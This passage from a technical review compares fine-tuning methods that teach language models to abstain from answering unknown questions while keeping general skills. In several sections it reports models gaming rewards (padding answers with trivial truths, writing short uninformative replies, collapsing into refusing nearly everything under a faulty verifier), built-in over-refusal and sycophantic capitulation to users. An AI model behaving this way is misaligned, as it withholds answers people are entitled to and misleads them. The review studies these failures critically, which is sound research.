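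*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a larger effect, with SFT lowering general scores by 33.2 points on average. In one test that required both mathematics and a particular format, correct answers rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model didn't follow the format.

### A LoRA model that kept its general skills

In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) found that small steps also worked best for LoRA. They trained Qwen3-8B at rank 32 to sort financial headlines into 35 kinds of event. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the 200,000 training headlines.

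A search of 432 training runs produced five settings that beat the unmodified model on every test. The table gives the range of their scores, each averaged over three seeds.

| Test | Unmodified model | Five selected settings |
|---|---|---|
| Headline classification | 77.3% | 80.0–80.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.2% | 62.5–62.8% |
| IFEval | 84.3% | 84.3–84.8% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 52.7% | 53.0–54.5% |

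Ashkboos and colleagues found that the learning rate and $\alpha$ mattered most. Four of the five settings used the low learning rate of 0.00005, and four used an $\alpha$ of 8. Both affect the adapter's effective step, which is the learning rate multiplied by $\alpha/r$.

These results show that LoRA can improve a task without measurable damage to general skills, but they don't show how often it will. The researchers chose the five settings partly for their general scores, and most settings in the search fell short on at least one test. GPQA has only 198 questions, so the small gains on it are within its usual variation between runs.

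The training targets were short labels, similar to short refusals. But the headline prompts, unlike unknown questions, are easy to recognise, so the model can learn new behaviour for them without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

### Mixing the weights after training

Model averaging lets a trainer reduce the change after training has finished. If $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the starting and fine-tuned weights, the averaged model has weights

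$$(1-a)\theta_0 + a\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

With LoRA, this is the same as multiplying the finished adapter by $a$, so a trainer can test many strengths without retraining.

In Lin and colleagues' experiment at the higher learning rate, averaging raised the general score from 38.1% to 64.4% but lowered the MedCalc score from 55.8% to 40.1%. Ordinary SFT at the lower learning rate was better on both measures. Averaging is therefore no substitute for a well-chosen learning rate, though it could help when someone else has already trained the model.

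For abstention, a researcher could also adjust $a$ so that two models abstain correctly at the same rate before comparing their side effects. But abstention may not change smoothly with $a$, because a refusal depends heavily on its first token.

### Giving less weight to tokens that conflict with the model

TALR and a more recent method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), reduce the influence of individual target tokens. TALR multiplies each token's loss by $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the target token and $\tau$ measures the typical loss in the current batch. It also sets a minimum weight so that no token is ignored.

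Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, argue that a token's probability is not enough to decide its weight in the training loss. A token can have a low probability because the model's prediction is uncertain, or because the model gives a different token high probability, which they call a "confident conflict". In their example, a model that confidently predicts "ball" is trained on the label "truncated icosahedron". Such targets produce large updates that can overwrite other knowledge.

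The researchers first tested ignoring every token in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. This nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks. Dropping the lowest-entropy tokens regardless of probability reduced the average mathematics score to 65.6%, so some of those tokens were useful for learning.

EAFT therefore reduces the weight gradually. It multiplies the loss on each token by

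$$\tilde H = \frac{H_{20}}{\ln 20},$$

where $H_{20}$ is the entropy over the model's 20 most likely tokens. The weight is close to 0 when the model is sure of its own choice and 1 when it considers all 20 equally likely.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions written by a larger model. They measured general performance with MMLU, IFEval and CLUEWSC, which tests whether a model can tell what pronouns refer to in Chinese. Each cell shows the average mathematics score, followed by the change in the average general score.

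| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-32B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.3 / 0 | 43.8 / 0 | 34.5 / 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 69.4 / −4.6 | 66.5 / −3.2 | 40.1 / −6.0 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 69.0 / −1.5 | 53.6 / −3.9 | 36.7 / −6.1 |
| TALR | 64.4 / −4.9 | 59.5 / −4.9 | 40.0 / −5.1 |
| EAFT | 69.3 / −1.0 | 65.5 / −1.1 | 39.4 / −3.9 |

EAFT kept most of the gain in mathematics and reduced the loss of general performance by between a third and four fifths. (The three published scores for Qwen3-4B after ordinary SFT average 76.8, not 76.5, so its loss should be 4.3 points.) TALR lost more general performance than ordinary SFT in two of the three models, which conflicts with Lin and colleagues' results. A method's success on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

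EAFT also reduced the loss in general capabilities from 4.8 to 1.6 points after medical training, with no loss of medical accuracy. After training on software tool use, it reduced the loss from 6.3 to 3.6 points. But in that test, ordinary SFT raised the tool score by only 0.9 points, and EAFT raised it by only 0.3.

Abstention training is harder for EAFT, because its purpose is to override some of the model's confident answers. Suppose the starting model gives the refusal's first token a 1% probability on two questions. On the DuBridge question, it gives "Music" 98% and some other token 1%. On the other question, it divides the remaining 99% evenly among nine guesses that start with different tokens. The weights on the refusal token would be:

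| Question | TALR with τ = 1 | EAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Confident guess of "Music" | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Nine equally likely guesses | 0.01 | 0.74 |

TALR would barely teach the refusal on either question at first, unless its minimum weight were higher. EAFT would teach the refusal almost 20 times as strongly on the uncertain question as on the confident one. Like CRaFT, EAFT would concentrate on questions where the model is already uncertain, which could limit damage but leave confident false answers uncorrected.

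Diao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, warning that EAFT can protect hallucinations if the starting model is confidently wrong and that it is unsuitable for replacing an existing belief. The refusal's weight can change during training, however. If training on other questions raised the refusal's probability on the DuBridge question to 50%, its weight would rise to at least 0.23. A test on abstention data would be needed to find out whether this happens in practice and whether over-refusal comes with it.

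### Protecting abstention from other training

Some targeted methods address the reverse problem. They try to preserve a model's tendency to abstain while it learns new facts or a new subject, or to restore that tendency afterwards.

*SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on new facts. Two of its datasets contained invented facts, and a third covered news from January to June 2025. Before this training, Llama answered that it had no information when asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced in April 2025. After LoRA training on an unrelated set of invented facts, it answered "Ringo Starr's". The correct answer was Pope Francis's.

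Sparse entity-aware tuning (SEAT) is designed to prevent this in two ways. It freezes a random set of weights, which limits how far the model's internal activations can drift. It also replaces the subject of each training example with an invented name and adds a forward KL penalty that keeps the model's response to the altered example close to the original response. If the model learns a fact about one person, the penalty discourages it from inventing a similar fact about another.

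The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which human judges found that the model acknowledged it didn't know. Each cell shows Llama first, then Qwen.

| Method | Invented facts (PISTOL) | Invented facts (TOFU) | News from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| LoRA | 0 / 4.7 | 12.7 / 15.2 | 0 / 5.8 |
| R-Tuning | 0.5 / 5.2 | 2.1 / 18.9 | 0 / 6.8 |
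| Replay | 80.6 / 63.9 | 48.7 / 73.3 | 65.4 / 78.0 |
| SEAT | 95.4 / 100 | 97.7 / 99.4 | 97.7 / 100 |

Every method taught the new facts almost perfectly. LoRA preserved very little abstention, so training fewer parameters was not enough. Shen and colleagues report that SEAT needed both of its parts.

They link abstention to drift with an inequality. Let $h_\theta(Q)$ be the model's final internal state for question $Q$, and let $S$ score its tendency to abstain. If small changes in the state can cause only small changes in $S$, then for some constant $C$,

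$$\big|\mathbb{E}[S_\theta]-\mathbb{E}[S_{\theta_0}]\big| \le C\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta(Q)-h_{\theta_0}(Q)\rVert.$$

The average is over questions on which the model should abstain. The same reasoning applies to over-refusal if the average is over questions the model can answer. Abstention training has to change the model's internal states for unknown questions, but it could try to preserve those for known questions.

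SEAT can't do this without modification, because its penalty would preserve any guesses the starting model makes about an invented name. A trainer could instead substitute a familiar name. For example, while teaching the model to refuse the question about DuBridge's field, the trainer could penalize it for changing its answer about Einstein's. This would be a form of the selective KL penalty applied to questions that closely resemble the refused ones.

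### Restoring selected neurons

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repairs a model after fine-tuning has weakened its abstention. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained much less after the researchers trained it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. Just 60 steps of refusal-aware tuning restored much of its abstention. A simple classifier could also still distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's internal states. The researchers conclude that the model still recognised the difference but had stopped expressing it.

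Shen and colleagues plotted internal states and reached a different conclusion, because the two kinds of question became hard to tell apart after fine-tuning. The results may be compatible, since a plot shows only a few directions while a classifier can use all of them. The classifier was trained on FalseQA, so it may have detected false premises rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR) works in four steps.

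1. It uses the squared gradients of the loss to estimate how important each neuron is for honesty, $s_{\text{hon}}$, and for the new task, $s_{\text{task}}$.
2. It ranks neurons by $s_{\text{hon}}\log(s_{\text{hon}}/s_{\text{task}})$, which favours those that matter for honesty but not for the task.
3. It selects the layers where fine-tuning moved these neurons furthest, and returns the neurons to their earlier values.
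4. It makes a small adjustment to the restored neurons so that they work with the rest of the fine-tuned model.

On HotpotQA, refusal-aware tuning lowered accuracy from 30.65% to 27.05%, while HCNR lowered it only to 30.30%.

The honesty results are less impressive. Shi and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the difference between the refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions. If a test has equal numbers of both, and the model refuses a share $R$ of the unanswerable ones and $F$ of the answerable ones, then

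$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R+F}.$$

A model that refuses everything scores 66.7%. Solving for $R$ and $F$ gives the refusal rates below, with unanswerable questions first and answerable ones second. The three test sets come from UnknownBench.

| Test set | After HotpotQA training | After refusal-aware tuning | After HCNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 50% / 26% | 86% / 65% | 89% / 71% |
| NEC | 24% / 10% | 98% / 89% | 82% / 46% |
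| RefuNQ | 20% / 3% | 83% / 51% | 79% / 41% |

On NEC, refusal-aware tuning raised the F1 score from 35.5% to 68.3%, but only by making the model refuse nearly everything. HCNR was more selective on NEC and RefuNQ, but it also made the model refuse many more answerable questions, though the model may not have known all the answers. Someone who looked only at HotpotQA accuracy would think HCNR had almost no side effects.

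### Training selected attention heads

Pinpoint tuning comes closest to targeted honesty training, because it trains selected components to change the unwanted behaviour itself. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* applies it to sycophancy in Llama-2 and Mistral chat models, testing them by having a user challenge the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Before training, Llama-2-13B wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.92% of questions and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 81.11%.

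To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers gave the model two versions of the user's reply, one that doubted the answer and one that supported it. They then replaced a head's output on the doubtful version with its output on the supportive one. If this made the model less likely to start its response with "Apologies", that head contributed to the sycophancy.

Only about 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. As the researchers disabled more of these heads, the share of responses containing an apology fell from 100% to 18%. They then trained the most influential heads and froze everything else, including the feed-forward layers. Other research suggests that these layers store much of a model's factual knowledge.

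The paper measures general skills with five datasets that cover reasoning, arithmetic and coding. It reports that ordinary SFT weakened these skills, while pinpoint tuning reduced sycophancy at least as well and largely preserved them. This is encouraging for abstention training, which also changes how a response begins. But a head that affects apologies may also affect other behavior, so general skills still need to be tested even when only a few heads are trained.

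Applying the method to abstention would require pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the model should decline. Such pairs are easy to write for unanswerable questions. A trainer could ask about the lifespan of a lion and then about that of the Leogoteo, an invented animal, and find the heads that respond to the invented one. For questions whose answers the model doesn't know, the trainer could pair an airline whose headquarters it knows with one whose headquarters it doesn't. But the two names would also differ in how common they are, so the method might find heads that respond to rare names. Training those heads could teach the model to decline questions about obscure subjects even when it knows the answer.

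## Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

On-policy training draws new responses from the current model at every step. Asked the DuBridge question eight times, the model might answer "Music" five times, answer "Physics" once and decline twice. Reinforcement learning then scores each response.

Responses that the model wrote before training started, like those Cheng and colleagues used, become less typical of the model as its weights change, so training on them isn't on-policy.

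Sampling at every step also avoids the dynamic conflict that Zhu and colleagues describe, because the incentive to refuse a question can disappear once the model starts answering it correctly.

### How GRPO compares responses

GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question and compares their rewards. If response $i$ has reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

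Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Some other algorithms need a second large model to estimate how good a typical response is, but GRPO uses the group's average reward.

GRPO also limits each update. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the response. For each token, GRPO maximises

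$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% in one update brings no further benefit. Most versions also subtract a KL penalty, weighted by β.

### When a refusal has a positive advantage

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, use GRPO with a ternary reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a group has $c$ correct answers, $w$ wrong answers and $a$ abstentions. Its mean reward is $(c-w)/G$, so if the standard deviation is $s$, each abstention has the advantage

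$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{0 - (c-w)/G}{s} = \frac{w-c}{G\,s}.$$

This is positive exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. The number of abstentions affects the size of the advantage but not its sign.

Take a group of eight with one correct answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions. The mean reward is $(1-3)/8 = -0.25$, and the standard deviation is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1+3}{8} - 0.25^2} \approx 0.66.$$

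An abstention therefore has an advantage of $0.25/0.66 \approx 0.38$. The table compares this with two other rewards for the same group.

| Reward for correct, abstaining, wrong | Advantage if correct | Advantage if abstaining | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 1.89 | 0.38 | −1.13 |
| 1, −1, −1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −1.29 |

The ternary reward encourages abstaining here, but it encourages the correct answer five times as strongly. The second reward scores abstaining the same as a mistake, so it can never encourage abstaining. The third scores abstaining the same as a correct answer.

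Wei, Yang and colleagues call a group "anti-abstention" if it includes an abstention and at least one correct answer, and they say that such groups penalise abstaining. This is true only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones. The group above fits their definition, yet its abstentions have a positive advantage.

They do report that abstention fell during training in such groups. This is consistent with the formula, since correct answers may have outnumbered wrong ones in most of them. The balance can also shift as the model learns. If two of the three wrong answers in the example became correct, the advantage of abstaining would change from 0.38 to −0.38.

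The same rule applies on average to questions the model can't tell apart. If its attempts are correct with probability $q$, an attempt earns $q - (1-q) = 2q-1$, so abstaining is better when $q$ is below one half. With a reward of $t$ for abstaining, the threshold becomes

$$q < \frac{1+t}{2}.$$

A ternary reward with $t=0$ therefore teaches the model to abstain on questions it would answer correctly up to half the time. Some over-refusal is built into this design, and the trainer can adjust it by changing $t$.

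### TruthRL's results

Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with web pages. They tested the models on CRAG and three other factual datasets, with and without retrieved documents. The prompt always allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Each cell gives the average percentages of correct and wrong answers, in that order.

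| Method | Qwen, no documents | Llama, no documents | Qwen, documents | Llama, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.7 / 61.4 | 32.1 / 53.1 | 38.6 / 46.5 | 37.7 / 54.1 |
| R-Tuning | 9.8 / 11.3 | 19.9 / 33.5 | 37.7 / 35.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 |
| GRPO, rewarding only correct answers | 28.6 / 70.6 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 |
| TruthRL | 18.6 / 12.9 | 31.0 / 20.5 | 37.6 / 14.6 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

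The version of R-Tuning used here replaces answers with refusals and labels a question unknown only if all 256 sampled responses are wrong. When given no documents, Qwen made about as many mistakes after R-Tuning as after TruthRL, but gave almost twice as many correct answers after TruthRL. This is close to a comparison at equal caution, and it clearly favours TruthRL.

TruthRL lowered the share of correct answers by at most 4.1 points from the starting model, and in one case raised it by 6.7. But GRPO without any reward for abstaining gave 5.7 to 10.3 points more correct answers than TruthRL. Practice on factual questions therefore partly hid the loss from learning to abstain. The paper doesn't test the models when they are required to answer, so it's unclear how many of the lost answers they still knew.

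The only skill it measures outside factual questions is school mathematics, with GSM8K.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| SFT on reference answers | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| SFT on the model's own reasoning | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

After R-Tuning on factual questions, the model declined nine out of ten mathematics problems. But refusals can't be the only cause of damage, because SFT on reference answers lowered accuracy by 67 points without any refusals. This is probably because the SFT targets gave answers without reasoning, so the model stopped working through the problems.

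SFT on the model's own reasoning did much less harm, even though some of its targets ended in "I don't know". Much of TruthRL's advantage over R-Tuning on this test may therefore come from letting the model keep its own way of reasoning, which doesn't require reinforcement learning. TruthRL's 1.6-point gain over the starting model could be due to chance. TruthRL's effects on coding, writing and instruction following remain unmeasured.

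### The size of the abstention reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining. The table shows the results on CRAG. The figures for correct answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for declining from −0.5 to 0 prevented about seven wrong answers for each correct answer lost. Raising it again to 0.5 eliminated more correct answers than wrong ones. With this second increase, the model declined another 9.7% of the test, and its share of correct answers fell by 6.1 points. If the two models differ only in how many questions they decline, accuracy on the newly declined questions was 63% before the increase, within the 50% to 75% range that the thresholds predict.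 The same calculation for the first increase gives only 13%, below the predicted range of 25% to 50%.

The paper concludes that an abstention reward of 0 is best, but it scores models by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones and counting abstentions as 0. This is the same as the average training reward at $t=0$, so the score favours that choice. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score about 52 and the one trained with 0 about 49. A developer therefore has to decide how bad a wrong answer is before choosing the reward.

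The reward may control coverage less reliably than these three runs suggest, since TruthRL's coverage barely changed when Zhang, Wang and colleagues varied the reward.

### Collapse into abstention

Reinforcement learning can also make a model refuse almost everything. This happened in TruthRL when the researchers checked answers with a simple rule instead of a language model. Wrong answers fell to 3.6% of the test questions, but the published scores imply that the model declined about 96% and got almost none right.

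The group formula may explain how this happens. Suppose a group has four correct answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones, so GRPO should discourage abstaining. If the rule rejects three of the correct answers because their wording differs from the reference, the group appears to have one correct answer and five wrong ones, and abstaining gets a positive advantage. Because this error favors abstention on many questions, the model learns to abstain more often.

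Replacing the rule with a language model that could recognise differently worded answers prevented the collapse. A trainer can check for this problem in advance by measuring how often the verifier rejects good answers. Lowering the reward for abstention would leave the faulty labels in place, though the problem could easily be mistaken for an abstention reward that is too high.

The researchers also tried giving the model extra information about what it knew, by rewarding abstention with 1 and penalising every other response on questions that the starting model had got wrong in all 256 samples. Correct answers minus wrong answers, averaged over the four datasets, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed. Fixed targets in SFT have the same weakness.

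### Why fresh samples may reduce forgetting

Two studies of other kinds of fine-tuning found that reinforcement learning damages general capabilities less than SFT does. *RL's Razor* trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, trying dozens of settings for SFT and for GRPO without a KL penalty. It then tested the models on six general benchmarks, including coding and instruction following. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained with GRPO had forgotten less.

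The researchers looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was the forward KL divergence from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task. They first tested it on a small image classifier, which they trained to sort digits into odd and even while measuring how much it forgot about recognising clothes. A curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the classifier and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the classifier. Limiting changes to the weights may therefore be a rather indirect way to protect a model's capabilities.

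To see which part of GRPO reduced forgetting, the researchers compared four training methods on the science questions. Two used answers sampled from the current model (on-policy), and two used fixed data. One method of each kind also trained against wrong answers. Both on-policy methods caused less forgetting, whether or not they used wrong answers, so the fresh samples seem to be what reduced it.

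The paper's mathematical argument concerns a reward that is either 0 or 1. Let $S$ be the set of responses that earn 1, and let $\pi_0(S)$ be the starting model's probability of producing one of them. For any distribution $q$ that always earns the reward,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \log \pi_0(S).$$

The first term is zero when $q$ keeps the rewarded responses in their original proportions. Under idealised assumptions, on-policy training converges to this closest solution. SFT fits the distribution of its targets, which may be much further away.

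Abstention is a simple example, though the paper doesn't test it. Suppose the starting model answers the DuBridge question with "I'm not sure" 4% of the time and "I don't know" 1% of the time, and the reward accepts any refusal. On-policy training would raise these to 80% and 20%, a divergence from the starting model of $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$ nats. SFT on "I don't know" alone would end at $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$ nats. SFT on a formal apology that the starting model gives once in 10,000 responses would end at about 9.2 nats.

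Any method that makes the model refuse this question every time must move it by at least 3.0 nats of KL, so on-policy training can only avoid movement beyond that minimum. SFT could avoid it too if its targets were the model's own refusals in their original proportions. In the image experiment, the model forgot even less with SFT than with reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the SFT labels to minimise KL.

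*Retaining by Doing* compares SFT and GRPO on larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The SFT targets were correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. After training a model on one task, the researchers tested it on the other tasks and on a harder mathematics test and two safety tests. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on everything else, in percentage points.

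| New task | Llama, SFT | Llama, GRPO | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT did better than GRPO on instruction following but caused more forgetting. On the arithmetic puzzles, GRPO improved performance much more than SFT and caused no measurable forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference except when training Llama on instruction following, so the penalty can't be the main reason GRPO caused so little forgetting.

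SFT on responses the model generated once, before training, still caused severe forgetting. When the researchers generated new responses at the start of each pass through the data, there was little or no forgetting, and the model did about as well on the new task as after ordinary SFT, or better. For abstention SFT, this suggests regenerating both the answers and the labels before each pass, which would take much less compute than sampling at every step. The researchers didn't test this on abstention.

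The two studies disagree about the link between KL and forgetting, which *Retaining by Doing* reports "does not always hold" in its experiments. A trainer can use KL as an early warning, but the model's skills still need to be tested directly when KL is low.

There is some evidence that fresh samples also help with abstention. TruthRL compares its method with DPO on fixed pairs and with DPO that collected new pairs each round. Averaged over the four factual datasets, wrong answers made up 51.1% of responses with fixed pairs, 31.7% after the best round of new pairs, and 18.8% with TruthRL's method. A fourth round of DPO raised the share of wrong answers back up to 42.8%. This experiment didn't measure general capabilities.

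### Binary RAR's reward

Binary retrieval-augmented reward (RAR) has been tested for its effects on general capabilities more broadly than any other on-policy training that encourages abstention. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used it in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, two models that reason before answering.

The training prompts are user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. The researchers kept those that called for checkable facts and saved up to ten relevant web pages for each. At every training step, the model writes eight responses to each of 16 prompts. A search tool picks the passages most relevant to each response, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the response contradicts them. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise.

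An incomplete response or a refusal can still earn a reward of 1. An invented detail also passes if the passages don't mention the subject. The reward therefore measures whether a response contradicts the passages, not whether it is true, so the choice of web pages is important.

The researchers compared this with four other methods:

- SFT on the most factual of eight responses from the starting model
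- DPO on the pair of responses that differed most in factual accuracy and had similar lengths
- GRPO with a judge model's rating of overall quality, from 0 to 10
- GRPO with VeriScore, the share of a response's claims that the documents support

VeriScore is a continuous reward, so a response with one false claim among ten can still score 0.9.

### Fewer false claims and more abstention

Four tests measure false information. Two ask for long responses, either biographies or descriptions of people, places and other subjects, and are scored by the percentage of claims that are false. The other two, PopQA and GPQA, ask short questions, allow "I don't know", and are scored by the percentage of questions answered incorrectly.

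| Qwen3-8B | Biographies | Other subjects | PopQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 |
| SFT | 75.3 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 50.0 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 65.2 | 49.1 |
| GRPO with quality rating | 80.4 | 50.3 | 68.8 | 48.0 |
| GRPO with VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 |

The average error rate on short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 68.7% to 41.9%. The paper's abstract reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on PopQA and GPQA, but these figures are percentage points. The relative reductions were 62% and 43%.

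In the biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model mostly left out things it would have got wrong. It kept a much larger share of its correct claims than in Becker and colleagues' study, where Recall Rewrite lost half of them, although the models and tests were different.

On short questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA and 27.5% of GPQA. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 22.3% before training to 40.2% after it on PopQA, and from 49.4% to 60.9% on GPQA. These figures imply that the share of all questions answered correctly fell from about 20.4% to 18.0% on PopQA, and from about 48.8% to 44.2% on GPQA.

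In the forced-answer test, where the prompt required a best guess, accuracy rose slightly, from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. The model had kept its knowledge and was only withholding some of it. On PopQA, allowing the model to abstain lowered its share of correct answers by about 2.6 points, so it would have got only about 5% of the declined questions right if it had answered them.

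The same calculation for GPQA gives 17%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so chance or the change of prompt must have affected one of the scores. Qwen3-4B's forced accuracy did not change on PopQA but fell from 44.2% to 42.6% on GPQA.

### Ten tests of general capabilities

The forced-answer versions of PopQA and GPQA are two of ten general benchmarks. The other eight cover skills beyond factual question answering. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a judge model to compare open-ended responses. BBH tests reasoning, Minerva contains advanced quantitative problems, and MBPP+, like HumanEval+, tests coding.

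| Qwen3-8B | Start | SFT | DPO | Quality rating | VeriScore | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 55.7 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 17.4 | 18.3 | 18.0 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| IFEval | 87.2 | 86.9 | 84.5 | 82.2 | 88.7 | 85.2 |
| PopQA, forced | 20.2 | 20.4 | 18.6 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| GPQA, forced | 48.2 | 47.9 | 47.5 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 48.8 |
| BBH | 62.4 | 59.4 | 62.3 | 63.1 | 61.4 | 66.4 |
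| GSM8K | 92.8 | 91.6 | 90.8 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 93.4 |
| Minerva | 80.7 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 83.5 | 83.8 | 86.7 | 83.8 | 83.4 | 86.1 |
| MBPP+ | 67.4 | 67.0 | 67.8 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 |
| Average | 61.6 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

Binary RAR's average rose by 0.6 points, but most of this came from a 4-point gain on BBH. With Qwen3-4B, BBH fell by 2.4 points and the average fell from 58.7 to 58.2. The results suggest that the method did little damage to general skills, but not that it improves them. IFEval fell in both models, by 2.0 and 1.4 points. Each fall could be due to chance, but a small loss in instruction following is possible.

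The comparison with VeriScore shows that on-policy training doesn't protect every skill. Both rewards cut false claims about other subjects to about 29%, but with VeriScore, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2. In an average over ten tests, this 12.5-point loss shrinks to little more than a point. Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score fell less, from 41.7 to 38.4. The quality rating did more harm to that model, lowering its IFEval score from 86.1 to 74.3.

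Chen and colleagues attribute the VeriScore result to the ways a model can raise a continuous score without becoming more useful. Suppose a response has eight true claims and two false ones. Adding ten obvious or irrelevant truths raises its score from 0.8 to 0.9, even though both mistakes remain. The binary reward stays at 0 until the model corrects or removes both mistakes. In the researchers' examples, the VeriScore model writes vaguer, more general text.

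### A stopping rule that favours preservation

Chen and colleagues stopped training if a checkpoint fell more than 10% on any general benchmark, then used the same benchmarks to show that training had preserved general capabilities. A run that was about to do serious damage would have ended early, so the scores don't show what happens when training continues. A fairer test would choose the checkpoint with one set of benchmarks and report scores on another.

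The stopping rule can't explain the whole result. Training typically ran for 2,000 steps. The researchers stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 to limit the damage, but VeriScore's AlpacaEval score was still 23% below the starting model's. Binary RAR did better than VeriScore on both factual accuracy and AlpacaEval. Still, a developer who copies the method without the stopping rule shouldn't expect the same general scores.

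### Why the KL coefficient mattered

Under a binary reward, the model can also score higher on average by making fewer claims. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, a response with ten claims is free of errors 35% of the time, and a response with three claims is free of errors 73% of the time.

In the KL experiment, the model trained at β = 0.001 learned to write very short, uninformative responses, which contained few false claims but did worse on AlpacaEval. At β = 0.003, it stayed informative and still made fewer factual errors. The main experiments used 0.003 for Qwen3-4B but 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, whose AlpacaEval score held up. The paper doesn't name the model used in the KL experiment, so the failure at 0.001 may be specific to the smaller model or to a longer run.

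*Retaining by Doing* found that removing the KL penalty did little harm. The difference may come from the reward, because a model can't solve an arithmetic puzzle by saying less. A KL penalty seems more important when the reward has an easy shortcut, such as abstaining.

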